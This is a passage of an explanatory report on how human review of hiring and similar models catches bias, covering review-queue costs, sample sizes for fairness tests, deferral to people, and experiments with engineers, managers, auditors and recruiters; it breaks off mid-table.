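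Because faults are rare, most alarms are false even if the reviewer is fairly good. Out of 1,000 models, 50 have a fault and the reviewer finds 25 of them. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the reviewer also stops 95 of the 950 sound models, so 25 of the 120 alarms point to a real fault. Developers who see nearly four false alarms for every real one may start persuading the reviewer to let flagged models through. This would lower *d*, which counts only faults that get fixed.

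### How a queue reverses the result

The ten-day delay in the example consists of five days of review and five days of waiting for the reviewer. The wait depends on how busy the reviewer is. In the standard model of a queue with one server, the average wait is *s* × *ρ* / (1 − *ρ*), where *s* is the average time a review takes and *ρ* is the load, the share of the time the reviewer is busy. The table applies this formula to five-day reviews and leaves out false alarms.

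| Load | Average wait | Wait plus review | Cost of the review | Average gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 days | 10 days | 40,000 | +10,000 |
| 62.5% | 8.3 days | 13.3 days | 50,000 | 0 |
| 80% | 20 days | 25 days | 85,000 | −35,000 |
| 90% | 45 days | 50 days | 160,000 | −110,000 |

In this example, the gate is worth its delay because the reviewer is idle half the time, though a manager might see that time as room for more work. Models arrive irregularly, and a reviewer can't save unused hours from a quiet week for a busy one.

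The standard queueing formula assumes that models arrive for review at random times and that some reviews take much longer than others. If every review took exactly five days, the average wait for a review to start would be half as long. But at 90% load, a model would still take 27.5 days to get through review, including the wait, and the company would lose 42,500 on each review.

This is the main argument for selective triggers. A reviewer at 90% load handles 18 models in 100 working days. Suppose a trigger sends only nine of them to review, including 80% of the faults. The load falls to 45% and the total delay to about nine days, while the chance of a fault among the selected models rises from 5% to 8%. Each review now prevents 80,000 of harm at a cost of about 37,000. Among the nine models that aren't reviewed, the chance of a fault is 2%, so a review would prevent only 20,000 of harm.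 Even a company that chose nine models at random would gain about 13,000 on each review, simply because the queue is shorter.

Hiring a second reviewer would also work. If the two shared the queue, each would be busy 45% of the time, and the average wait would drop to 1.3 days. If the 10,000 is a reviewer's pay for five days, and the company also pays for idle time, each review costs about 41,000. Reviewing all 18 models would then be worthwhile again, though less so than reviewing the right nine.

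### How many people a numerical trigger needs

A trigger can also be a measured gap, such as a difference between men's and women's selection rates. Small samples make such gaps unreliable. Statisticians describe a test by its significance level, the chance that it signals a gap where none exists, and its power, the chance that it detects a gap of a given size. The usual choices are 5% and 80%. If the true selection rates are *a* and *b*, the number of people the test needs in each group is approximately

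*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)] / (*a* − *b*)²

where 1.96 corresponds to the significance level and 0.84 to the power. For rates of 20% and 15%, this gives 7.84 × 0.2875 / 0.0025, or about 900 people per group. The company in the example, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women, has just enough. To detect half the gap, 20% against 17.5%, it would need about 3,800 per group. A large majority doesn't make up for a small minority either. Even with unlimited numbers in the comparison group, the test needs about 400 people in the smaller one.

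Many companies would want an answer sooner. If the 2,000 applications arrive evenly over a year, about 83 men and 83 women apply each month. A monthly significance test would then detect the gap between 20% and 15% in only about one month in seven. An alert set at the four-fifths threshold would go off in a little over half the months, but it would also go off in almost a quarter of months if both rates were really 20%. A single month's result is therefore weak evidence, whether or not the alert goes off.

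Testing more subgroups produces more false alarms. If an auditor runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level on a perfectly fair model, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Real subgroups overlap (Black women are counted among both women and Black applicants), so the exact figure will differ. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. This brings the overall chance back to about 5%, but the sample needed for each comparison grows from about 900 to about 1,700 people per group. A company testing small subgroups must therefore choose between missing many real gaps and filling its reviewer's queue with false alarms.

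### Passing single cases to a person

The same reasoning applies to case review, where the company decides which applications a recruiter should read. Models usually attach a probability to each prediction, so the company can use a rule that C. K. Chow derived in 1957 for machines that read printed characters. The machine should decline to decide when the expected cost of its error exceeds the fixed cost of declining. Suppose a wrong decision about an applicant costs 500 and a recruiter's review costs 100. The model should then send a recruiter every application for which its chance of being wrong exceeds 20%. This is the break-even formula for a single application, assuming the reviewer is always right.

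Recruiters also make mistakes and find some files hard, so learned deferral uses past human decisions to predict where a person would do better than the model. Passing a file to a recruiter makes sense if the model has a 25% chance of error and the recruiter has a 2% chance, but not if the chances are 30% and 40%, even though the model is more likely to be wrong in the second case. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) explains that some methods compare the model's confidence with a separate estimate of human error, while others train the model and the deferral score together.

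A fixed cut-off for sending cases to review ignores how many are already waiting. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) studies this problem for social media, where Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month. Its method estimates the harm from leaving a post to the model and compares it with the delay that one more review would cause for other posts. The delay estimate is based on the number of similar posts already waiting. Reviewers see even moderately doubtful posts when the queue is short, but only those where a mistake would do the most damage when it is long. In simulations, the method did much better than rules that ignore the queue.

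Lykouris and Weng also count the value of a review for later decisions, which Chow's rule omits. A review can improve those decisions because the model learns only from posts that people have reviewed. Their method therefore reserves some reviews for kinds of post about which the model has too little information. A hiring company could do the same for applicants with unusual careers, whom its model would otherwise keep rejecting without learning how they would have done. However, the analysis assumes that a reviewer always sees the true harm of a post, which is a strong assumption when checking for bias because the reviewer may share the prejudice in the data.

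### How deferral can widen gaps between groups

Passing a model's uncertain cases to people often doesn't help the groups for which the model works worst, even though it makes most of its mistakes on them. Erik Jones, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues reported this finding in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2021) and on the Stanford AI Lab's blog. One example is a model that looks for fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest drain, so the model can learn to look for the drain instead of the fluid. It then gives a confident "negative" to a patient who has the fluid but no drain yet, and a rule that passes on only uncertain cases never sends that patient's X-ray to a doctor.

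The researchers tested models on five datasets, letting them abstain more and more often. Average accuracy on the remaining cases rose reliably, but accuracy for the worst-off group did not. That group's accuracy fell on a hair-colour recognition task. On three other tasks it sometimes rose and sometimes fell, and it gained no more than ten percentage points until the models were abstaining on most cases. The researchers also proved that, for many common distributions of confidence, abstaining raises a group's accuracy if the model was initially right about at least half the group, and lowers it otherwise.

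Their measurements cover only the cases that the model keeps. Good human decisions on the rest could in principle close the gap, but they may not. Suppose a model is right about 900 of 1,000 men and 600 of 1,000 women, and passes recruiters the 100 files from each group that it is least certain about. It would have got 60 of these files wrong for men but only 50 for women, because it is more confident in its errors about women. If recruiters decide all 200 files correctly, accuracy rises to 96% for men and 65% for women, and the gap grows from 30 percentage points to 31.

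In tests by Jones and colleagues, the best remedy was to start from a model that was about equally accurate for every group. Training one requires knowing which groups matter and who belongs to them. *Fair Selective Classification Via Sufficiency* (2021) proves that abstaining improves performance for all groups if the model meets a condition called sufficiency, which roughly means that a given score is equally informative about everyone. David Madras and colleagues instead penalize unequal error rates while the system learns when to defer. A newer method, however, introduced in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026), has no explicit fairness constraint, and the paper warns that in lending, the pattern of deferrals could reveal demographic information. According to *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), existing benchmarks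 for medical images do not test fairness, deferral and workload together.

Deferral can also send reviewers a disproportionate share of one kind of case. Pesenti and colleagues trained systems on chest X-rays in which the rarer class made up 3.2% of the training images. When the systems deferred about a tenth of all X-rays, they deferred 38% to 48% of the rarer class. These classes are diagnoses, not groups of people, but a hiring model might likewise defer many applicants with foreign degrees if its training data included few of them. Human review could protect those applicants from a crude score, but they would wait longer for an answer.

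Reviewers can also become less accurate when most cases have the same answer. Pesenti and colleagues asked 226 people to sort 150 images of galaxies into "smooth" and "non-smooth". When half the images were smooth, participants classified 72% of the smooth ones correctly. When 90% were smooth, the figure was 62%. Participants probably expected a more even mix and began to doubt their judgement after a long run of the same answer, although the researchers call this explanation tentative. The chance *d* may therefore change with the trigger that selects the cases, whereas the shorter-queue calculation above held it fixed.

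### Skill and threshold

Whether reviewers report a fault depends on their sensitivity, which is how well they can detect faults, and their response bias, which is how readily they report one given the same evidence. This distinction comes from signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that deals with judgements from imperfect evidence. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs.

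Sensitivity and threshold can both be calculated from the share of faulty models that a reviewer reports, *h*, and the share of sound models that the reviewer reports, *f*. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) gives the usual formulas. Sensitivity is *d′* = *Z*(*h*) − *Z*(*f*), which is not the *d* used above, and the threshold is *c* = −½ [*Z*(*h*) + *Z*(*f*)]. *Z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 80% becomes 0.84. A higher *c* means the reviewer wants more evidence before reporting a model. The table compares two invented reviewers, using the costs from the original example and 40,000 for each false alarm.

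| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty models reported | 80% | 50% |
| Sound models reported | 20% | 5% |
| Sensitivity *d′* | 1.68 | 1.64 |
| Threshold *c* | 0 | 0.82 |
| Correct verdicts overall | 80% | 93% |
| Average gain per review | 32,400 | 8,100 |

Anna and Ben are about equally good at telling biased models from sound ones, but Ben is more reluctant to report bias. He is right more often because most models are sound and he flags fewer of them, yet his reviews are worth a quarter of Anna's. Accuracy is a poor measure of a reviewer's value because, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains, it reflects the threshold for reporting as well as the ability to distinguish the cases. Rewarding reviewers for accuracy would therefore encourage them to be as reluctant to report bias as Ben is.

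The best threshold for reporting a model can also be calculated. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) uses the standard result that this threshold depends on how common faults are, how sensitive the observer is and what each kind of mistake costs. In the example, Anna should report a model if the evidence is at least (0.95 / 0.05) × (40,000 / 2,000,000) = 0.38 times as likely to come from a faulty model as from a sound one. So she should report a model even if its results look somewhat more like those of a sound one. She would then catch 92% of the faults and stop 40% of the sound models. This calculation leaves out the queue, which so many false alarms would lengthen for everybody.

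A model's advice can move the threshold without the reviewer noticing. Benk and Miller asked 290 people to judge whether a certain theme was present in word puzzles, and gave some participants recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Those participants needed less evidence to say that a theme was present, but overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Knowing more about the task did not prevent the shift. Word puzzles are very different from hiring, but the result suggests that a company could introduce a model, see no change in its recruiters' accuracy, and miss that they now make different mistakes.

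When the problem under review is unfairness, a reviewer's measured accuracy also depends on the standard of fairness, which someone has to choose before anyone can count hits and false alarms. For example, if a reviewer flags the shortlisting model that uses one cut-off for everybody, that is a hit if the standard is equal selection rates and a false alarm if it is equal error rates.

### Reviewers who hold mistaken beliefs about a group

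The reviewers considered so far could be careless or reluctant, but not prejudiced. In *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021) model a person who overestimates the difference between two groups and makes the final decision after seeing a machine's prediction. They ask whether the prediction should take group membership into account.

Suppose men score two points higher than women on a later measure of job performance, but a recruiter believes the difference is ten. If the company applied the predictions automatically, a prediction that ignored sex would rate otherwise identical men and women equally, while one that used sex would rate the men two points higher. If the recruiter makes the decision, however, the prediction that uses sex leads to the smaller gap. A recruiter who sees a prediction that ignores sex learns how applicants perform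 on average but not how men and women differ, and so still assumes a ten-point difference. Separate predictions for men and women show the recruiter that the difference is smaller, and the recruiter revises the belief.

The size of the revision depends on how sure the recruiter is and how much data there is. In the simplest version of the model, with equal numbers of men and women, the gap in the recruiter's decisions becomes on average

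(*σ*² × *δ* + ½*n* × *τ*² × *Δ*) / (*σ*² + ½*n* × *τ*²)

where *δ* is the difference the recruiter believes in, *Δ* the true one, *n* the number of people in the data, *σ*² the variance of performance within each group and *τ*² the recruiter's uncertainty about each group's average. With *δ* = 10, *Δ* = 2, *n* = 200, *σ*² = 400 and *τ*² = 16, the gap falls from 10 to 3.6. With more data it approaches 2. A recruiter who is completely certain has a *τ*² of zero and doesn't change at all.

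The argument depends on the bias being an honest mistake, because a recruiter who simply prefers men has no reason to respond to better information. The argument also requires trustworthy data. If the performance ratings come from managers who underrated women, separate predictions for men and women would confirm the prejudice. The law may also forbid employers to use sex in a score.

In an experiment whose results they call preliminary, Gillis and colleagues also asked 1,241 people to guess how test-takers had done in mathematics, using average scores from similar people. When the averages combined men and women, participants guessed on average that men had done better, although women had. When the averages were separate, their average guesses for men and women did not differ detectably. This fits the model, but the mistake was subtler than open prejudice. Participants rated men and women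 of the same age and education about equally, and seem to have misjudged how education and age relate to women's scores. For such matched profiles, separate averages increased the difference in the guesses, in women's favour.

A system review that covers only the model can therefore reach the wrong verdict. A reviewer might approve a model because it ignores sex, while the recruiters who use it keep favouring men as much as before, so the reviewer needs to compare the final decisions.

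### The quantities nobody has measured well

Nobody has good general figures for most of the terms in the break-even formula. For *p*, the audits published in New York suggest that low selection-rate ratios are common, but employers with bad results had reason not to publish, and a low ratio isn't always a serious fault. Estimating *H* means putting a price on jobs people never got. A team may know what a late release costs in lost sales, but *v* should also include the effect on applicants, which is much harder to estimate.

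The chance that reviewers find a fault is hardly better known, and the available evidence is not encouraging. In a trial with 48 physicians, reported in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), only 12.5% said afterwards that they had noticed the AI becoming less reliable. The physicians were listening to heart sounds, so the figure doesn't carry over to auditors of hiring models. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) gives reasons why such measurements are scarce: fairness often has no agreed correct answer, proper tests need a lot of staff and expertise, and results from one workplace may not apply to another.

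A company could measure *d* for its own reviewers by planting known faults in test models and counting how many they report. Estimating a rate near 50% to within ten percentage points would take about 96 planted faults. At five days per review, that is 480 working days, or about two years of one reviewer's time. The result would cover only the kinds of fault the company planted.

Because the formula multiplies three uncertain quantities, their errors multiply too. If *p* could be anything from 2% to 10%, *d* from 20% to 80% and *H* from 500,000 to 5 million, the benefit of a review lies somewhere between 2,000 and 400,000, a range too wide to show whether a review costing 40,000 is worthwhile. The formula is more useful for finding decisions that don't depend on the unknown figure. In the queue at 90% load, a review costs 160,000. With *p* at 5% and *H* at 2 million, even a reviewer who found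 every fault would prevent only 100,000 of harm on average, so the company needs a shorter queue whatever *d* is.

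## Experiments with the people who build and audit models

The chance *d* that a team finds and fixes a bias fault depends on how developers and auditors behave. Researchers can study this behavior by giving many people the same task and randomly assigning them to different conditions. A difference between the resulting models then probably comes from the conditions rather than the people. Few researchers have done this for bias, and the main experiment dates from 2019.

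### An experiment with 400 engineers

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, asked about 400 machine-learning engineers to build a model that predicts people's mathematics scores from the biographical details on a job application. Each engineer then applied the model to 20,000 people who weren't in the training data. The scores came from a standardised test of adults run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The researchers randomly assigned each engineer to one of four conditions:

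- biased training data
- better training data, from a representative sample
- the biased data and a short reminder that algorithms can be biased
- the biased data, the reminder and a jargon-free paper on how to correct for a skewed sample

The registered plan for the experiment, also titled *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill and Dell'Acqua, 2019), describes the biased data as a "dataset of convenience" made up of people who fitted the stereotype about who is good at mathematics. If women with high scores are missing from a sample, a model trained on it learns that being a woman predicts a low score, even if women in the wider population do as well as men. A company's hiring records can have a similar defect because they cover only the people it hired.

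It is hard to know which kinds of people a sample has too few of, but an engineer who does know can correct for the gap by giving those people more weight. For example, if women with high scores appear half as often as they should, each of them can count twice.

Under the registered plan, freelancers competed for prizes and bonuses, while students received grades. To test whether stronger incentives reduce bias, the plan also randomly gave students a higher or lower pass mark and more or less extra credit. The engineers' rewards depended on accuracy among the 20,000 people, a representative group, so an engineer who corrected the skew could expect a better result. In a company that tests its models on its own skewed records, the same correction could make a model look less accurate.

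The researchers measured bias in two ways. They had the true scores of all 20,000 people, so they could see whose scores a model got wrong and in which direction. They also used the test described earlier for outside auditors, giving each model pairs of people who were identical except for gender and comparing the predicted scores. That test misses proxies, but the true scores, which have no equivalent for most employers, make up for this.

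### What changed the engineers' models

Biased predictions came mostly from biased training data. Engineers who received better data built less biased models. One-third of the benefit came from the engineers working longer on their models and responding more strongly to the incentives, probably because an extra hour of work achieves more with good data. Cowgill and colleagues give no other effect size in their four-page summary, so the experiment doesn't supply a value for *d*.

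The reminder made models more accurate, mainly by reducing variance (the scatter in their errors) rather than bias. Suppose predictions for women are on average 4 points too low, with a standard deviation of 6 points. The average squared error is then 4² + 6² = 52. If a reminder makes engineers more careful and the standard deviation falls to 4 points, the average squared error drops to 32. The model is more accurate, but its predictions for women are still 4 points too low on average.

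Engineers who understood the technical paper reduced bias, but most who received it did not follow its advice, and their models were worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder. The success of those who understood the paper is weaker evidence than the rest of the experiment, because the researchers could randomize only who received it. The engineers who understood it may have been more skilled to begin with.

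Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women or members of minorities wrote less biased models. They also found no evidence that engineers wrote less biased models if they showed little implicit bias on a test of how readily people associate gender with careers. However, only about 5% of the engineers were Black or Latino, around 20 people or five per condition, so a difference in that group would have to be very large to show up.

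The engineers' gender did matter when the researchers combined models. Two men's models tended to make the same errors, whereas a man's and a woman's were equally accurate but made different ones. If two models' errors have the same variance *σ*² and a correlation of *ρ*, the variance of their average is *σ*²(1 + *ρ*) / 2. In an invented example where each model has a typical error of 10 points, averaging reduces the error to 7.1 points if the errors are uncorrelated, but only to 9.5 if their correlation is 0.8. Averaging doesn't remove a bias that both models share, so if both underrate women by 4 points, the average does too. The result also doesn't show that a mixed team would notice more problems in a review meeting, because it is only about combining predictions.

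### What this means for checks on data and on finished models

The experiment supports fixing the data before engineers start building. If a company fixes it after they finish, it loses the extra work that good data would have encouraged. But none of the four conditions included a reviewer. The researchers knew what was wrong with the data and had a representative sample ready to replace it. A company's reviewer would have to notice the gap, and the company would then have to find the missing people, which may be impossible if it never hired them.

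The researchers' own measurements show that a check on the finished model can also find this kind of bias. Their check worked because they tested the models on a representative group and not on a portion of the skewed data, so such checks also depend on good data. A company that can afford only a small representative sample might do best to reserve it for testing.

About four-fifths of the engineers were participants in a university machine-learning bootcamp who did the task as graded homework. They had 1.2 years of work experience on average, although 31% had been software engineers at a household-name company. The other participants were 60 freelancers, out of a planned 200, with an average of 3.9 years' experience. There were only about 15 freelancers in each of the four conditions, too few to show whether experienced engineers respond differently to a reminder or to technical advice.

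Students working alone on homework also have no product manager pressing for a release and no colleague who can refuse to approve their model, so the experiment can't show how a gate would work in a company or how long it would delay a project. It also predates AI systems that can explain the technical paper or write the correction for engineers. Such systems might make it easier to follow the advice that most participants failed to follow.

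A later experiment suggests why developers may overlook bias in their own work. Ferman and Finamor (2025) gave a coding task to applicants for research jobs at an international economic organisation. They randomly varied whether a simple coding mistake would lead to an expected or an unexpected result. Applicants were almost 20% more likely to find the mistake when the result was unexpected. The task had nothing to do with fairness, but a developer who expects few women to qualify for an engineering job may likewise not look for an error when a hiring model selects few. Requiring a review regardless of the results would avoid this problem, at least if the reviewer doesn't share the developer's expectation.

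### How managers respond to arguments about fairness

Managers decide whether a company uses a model at all. In *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020) surveyed American adults with management experience in two studies of about 500 people each. Participants read one case about hiring and another about lending, and said whether they would recommend adopting the model. At the end of each case, they learned that the model treated groups unequally. The existing human decisions were even more unequal. A third of participants saw those figures automatically, another third could click to see them, and the rest were not told about them.

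In the first study, some participants read a newspaper-style opinion article before judging their second case. One article argued that AI can't be fully rid of bias, which the researchers call the "fatalistic" view. The other argued that a biased algorithm may still be fairer than the people it replaces. The table shows each article's effect compared with reading no article. The effects are in standard deviations, which measure how widely the answers varied.

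| | Fatalistic article | Comparison with people |
|---|---|---|
| View of the model's impact | −0.16 | +0.24 |
| Recommendation to adopt | −0.28 | +0.19 |
| Expected likelihood of lawsuits or bad publicity | +0.19 | −0.12 |

A shift of −0.28 would move a typical manager from the middle of the group to about the 39th percentile. The fatalistic article discouraged adoption even when managers imagined that engineers would spend six months working on the problem. In some analyses, its readers were also less interested in learning how unequal the existing process was.

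The second study tested whether an argument is more persuasive when it looks scientific. Participants read a report on the model by either a sociologist or a physicist. The physicist's report made the same points but repeated them in mathematical notation and used the typesetting common in scientific papers. The physicist's version raised recommendations to adopt the model by 0.27 standard deviations when it was favourable and lowered them by 0.21 when it was critical. The researchers changed the expert, the notation and the layout together, so the study doesn't show which change caused the effect.

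These findings matter at any gate where a manager can reject a model. A manager who sees only the model's selection-rate ratio of 0.75 may reject it and keep recruiters whose own ratio is 0.65. Cowgill and colleagues point out that human judgements are harder to audit, so rejecting the model may lower the risk of a lawsuit without reducing inequality. Putting both ratios on the approval form would take little work if the company already has the records. But the managers were answering survey questions, and up to 60% of them didn't make this kind of decision at work. The model was also the fairer option in every case, so the studies didn't test whether the comparison helps managers reject a model that is worse than the people it would replace.

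### How the layout of a report affects what auditors examine

Software can compare many groups on many measures and flag suspicious differences, but a person has to decide which of them matter. Law, Malik and colleagues tested two ways of presenting these results with 16 people at a large technology company who had experience training models (*The Impact of Presentation Style on Human-In-The-Loop Detection of Algorithmic Bias*, 2020).

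Each participant played a consultant auditing two invented companies' models, which rated employees as below, meeting or above requirements. For each combination of ethnicity and gender, the software calculated overall accuracy and three rates for each of the three ratings, making ten measures in all. It flagged 12 results per model because they differed significantly from those of everyone outside the group. One version listed only the flagged results, and participants had to click on a group to see the others. The other version showed everything and highlighted the flagged results. Everyone used both versions, in varying order and for up to ten minutes each, and marked the results they wanted to investigate.

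| Average per participant | List of flagged results | Everything, with highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged results chosen | 8.2 | 7.3 |
| Unflagged results chosen | 0.6 | 2.3 |
| Minutes taken | 6.6 | 7.7 |

Only the difference in unflagged results was statistically significant. Participants chose far fewer of these results with the list, even though Law and colleagues had told them how to open the hidden results. Some of these results deserved attention. One participant picked out a group with low accuracy because the training data contained few people like them. Software that flags only significant differences is likely to miss such groups.

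Some flagged results may also be false alarms, because the software makes so many comparisons. The study can't show which layout led to better decisions, because the researchers counted what participants chose and had no list of real faults to compare those choices with. They suggest a list when there are many results and missing one matters little, and the full display when there are few results and a complete review is important. Hiring often involves many groups and requires a complete review, a combination they say researchers have hardly studied.

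The list saved a little over a minute, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The scope of the review probably affects speed more. In a pilot, some participants spent more than two hours on one model when the researchers didn't limit which groups to examine.

### Trials of checklists, toolkits and audit tools

Few experiments have yet tested the tools that companies give to developers and auditors. The evaluations listed in *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?* (2025) are classifications of tools and interviews, including one set with 20 practitioners. Such work can show what developers like or find confusing, but not whether their models become fairer.

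Several recent studies have tested audit tools, mostly for generative AI. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), 71 students carried out audits both with and without AI agents, and about half used the agents first. Four industry practitioners then evaluated the system and a display of the students' reports. The researchers chose students to stand in for ordinary users, so the comparison provides little evidence about professional auditors.

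In the *Vipera* (2025) study, participants used an audit tool and simpler versions of that tool to examine the image generator Stable Diffusion XL. They could write most of their own prompts, which makes it hard to count the faults each person missed. *Seeing Twice* (2025) is about comparing the output of image generators side by side. Measuring any improvement in finding bias would require large controlled experiments, which the paper leaves to future work.

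*Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) reports a usability test that points to a risk similar to the one Law and colleagues found. Three of the five participants looked first at a tool's overall fairness score and examined the individual measures only if that score was low. An auditor who does this could miss a serious gap that the overall score hides. Five people are too few to show how common the habit is.

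No published trial appears to have randomly assigned project teams to work with or without a fairness checklist. The nearest evidence comes from the reminders in the experiment with engineers. In a footnote to their study of managers, Cowgill and colleagues call simple reminders one of the most effective ways to get engineers to make a hiring algorithm fairer. This claim is stronger than the summary of the engineers' experiment, which says that reminders mainly reduced scatter. A checklist that only tells developers to think about bias may have the same limited effect. One that requires them to compare the training data with the population might do more, but nobody has tested this.

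A proper trial could give every team data with the same planted fault and count how many teams find and fix it. According to the sample-size formula from the previous section, researchers would need about 90 teams with the checklist and 90 without it to detect a rise in *d* from 50% to 70%. If each team worked for a week, the trial would take 180 team-weeks and would still cover only one kind of fault.

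## Experiments with people who review a model's recommendations

Whether case review makes decisions fairer depends partly on what the reviewers would have decided without the model. Researchers can test this by randomly assigning some people to see a model's advice and others to decide alone. They can also deliberately bias the model and see whether reviewers correct the bias.

Early experiments of this kind dealt with criminal courts, and their findings on race were mixed. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) recruited people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid jobs, to judge defendants awaiting trial, and showed some of them a risk score from a model. According to *Do I Look Like a Criminal?* (2020), a later study of similar judgements, participants who saw the score were more likely to predict a high risk for Black defendants. The same study notes that another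 experiment, by Dressel and Farid, found no effect of race on people's predictions.

Green and Chen also studied lending. *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, a NeurIPS abstract for a talk on their joint work, reports that people who saw risk scores became more averse to risk and more biased. The added aversion to risk matters because a judge has to weigh risk against other aims, such as a defendant's liberty. Green and Chen point out in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2020) that better predictions may therefore not lead to better decisions.

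### Professionals choosing applicants in Italy and Germany

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) ran a large experiment with hiring and lending professionals. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) examines whether human oversight, which EU law will require for AI systems used in these decisions, prevents discrimination. A 2024 conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, also describes the experiment.

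They first recruited 528 people in the two countries to play the applicants. Each person added up sets of four numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for job performance, and the average score was 61 correct. Each also received a loan of 100 points, worth €4.30, which grew to 300 points, and decided how much to pay back. On average, they repaid 108 points.

From these results, the researchers trained two models for hiring and two for lending. Each predicted whether an applicant would be among the top 30%. The "generic" models used age, education, income, gender, nationality and an interview score based on questions about motivation and self-confidence. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality. The researchers had first tried software that corrects models for bias, but could not get satisfactory results for gender and nationality at the same time. Income may still be a proxy for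 gender, so "fair" means only that the models were not given gender or nationality directly.

The reviewers were 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking. The researchers randomly gave 474 of them a fair model, 477 a generic one and 460 no model. Participants first stated which characteristics they cared about and which kind of applicant they preferred. They then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The models graded every characteristic on a five-step scale from "− −" to "+ +" and gave each applicant an overall grade.

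Participants knew whether their model was generic or fair. The researchers told the generic group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate, and told the fair group that it would not. Both groups also saw a table of the characteristics their model favoured. The generic models strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans.

### What the professionals did with the advice

The professionals made little use of either kind of model. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher than the other's, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They followed the fair models no more often than the generic ones.

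Ignoring the advice cost participants a little money. Those in human resources earned 4 points for every sum that a person they hired got right. With either model, the applicants they chose averaged 59.9 correct sums, compared with 64.8 for those the generic model recommended and 61.2 for those the fair model recommended. Following the generic model would have earned a participant about 84 cents more, and following the fair one about 22 cents more. These gains are probably overestimates, because the models were trained on data from the same 528 people they assessed.

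The advice still changed whom participants chose. Without a model, participants choosing between a man and a woman who were otherwise alike picked the woman about 54% of the time, although 51% of participants had said beforehand that they preferred men. With a fair model, the preference for women disappeared.

The two publications differ on how the generic models affected gender bias. The conference paper says that the preference for women turned into discrimination against them. The longer report's detailed analysis finds that bias against men shrank overall and turned into bias against women among male participants. In both accounts, the models pushed choices towards men. Selection rates can look equal when the model and the reviewers have opposite biases that cancel out.

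The generic models made participants less likely to choose Italian applicants. German participants already favoured German applicants, and they continued to do so with the fair models. Participants' own preferences influenced their choices about equally whether they had a fair model, a generic model or no model. This is evidence against a concern from earlier research that prejudiced people might use an unbiased score as a baseline and then discriminate more precisely.

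Afterwards, participants rated the fair and generic models as equally fair, despite what the researchers had told them. How much they said they had relied on the model was also unrelated to how often they had followed it. A company that asks its recruiters whether they depend on a model may therefore learn very little.

Gaudeul and colleagues interpret the low agreement as algorithm aversion. Participants may also have been guessing. Few recruiters know whether income or age predicts how fast someone adds up numbers, and the participants without a model did no better than chance.

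Low agreement can make a biased model look harmless. Suppose a model recommends the man in every pair of a man and a woman, and reviewers follow it 55% of the time. Women then get 45% of the places, and the ratio of their selection rate to men's is 45 / 55 = 0.82. This passes the four-fifths rule, although no reviewer noticed or corrected the bias.

The researchers later interviewed 13 of the professionals, who said they represented their employer's point of view and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They wanted clearer rules on when to override a model and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) therefore recommends such guidance. It also recommends continuously monitoring the final decisions and giving reviewers data on their own performance and possible biases. The experiment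 didn't test whether any of these measures work.

### Résumé screening with racially biased recommendations

Reviewers followed the advice much more closely in an American experiment. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked people to screen résumés for 16 occupations, eight of high status, such as nurse practitioner, and eight of low status, such as housekeeper. The researchers analysed 1,526 screenings by 528 online participants, who did not need to be recruiters.

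In each screening, a participant had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and choose three men to interview. Two candidates were white, and another two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. Names and memberships, such as treasurer of an Asian student union, signalled their ethnicity. These four were about equally qualified, as the researchers had generated their work histories with a language model and picked the most similar ones after 40 people rated them. The researchers included a fifth, unqualified candidate to check whether participants were paying attention and to help hide the study's purpose.

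A participant who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose two people from one group and one from the other. The researchers measured how often white candidates got two of the three places.

Each participant did one screening without recommendations and then three with them, in random order. The researchers set the recommendations themselves instead of using a live AI system. In the neutral condition, the simulated AI recommended one candidate from each group. In the severe condition, it recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. The rates for the moderate condition came from tests in which three real language models ranked résumés. For some participants, the researchers reversed the direction of the moderate and severe bias to see whether people would follow advice that contradicted common stereotypes.

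The table shows the researchers' statistical estimates of how often white candidates were favored. Each "AI" column gives the rate in the model's recommendations.

| Recommendations | AI, high-status jobs | People, high-status jobs | AI, low-status jobs | People, low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
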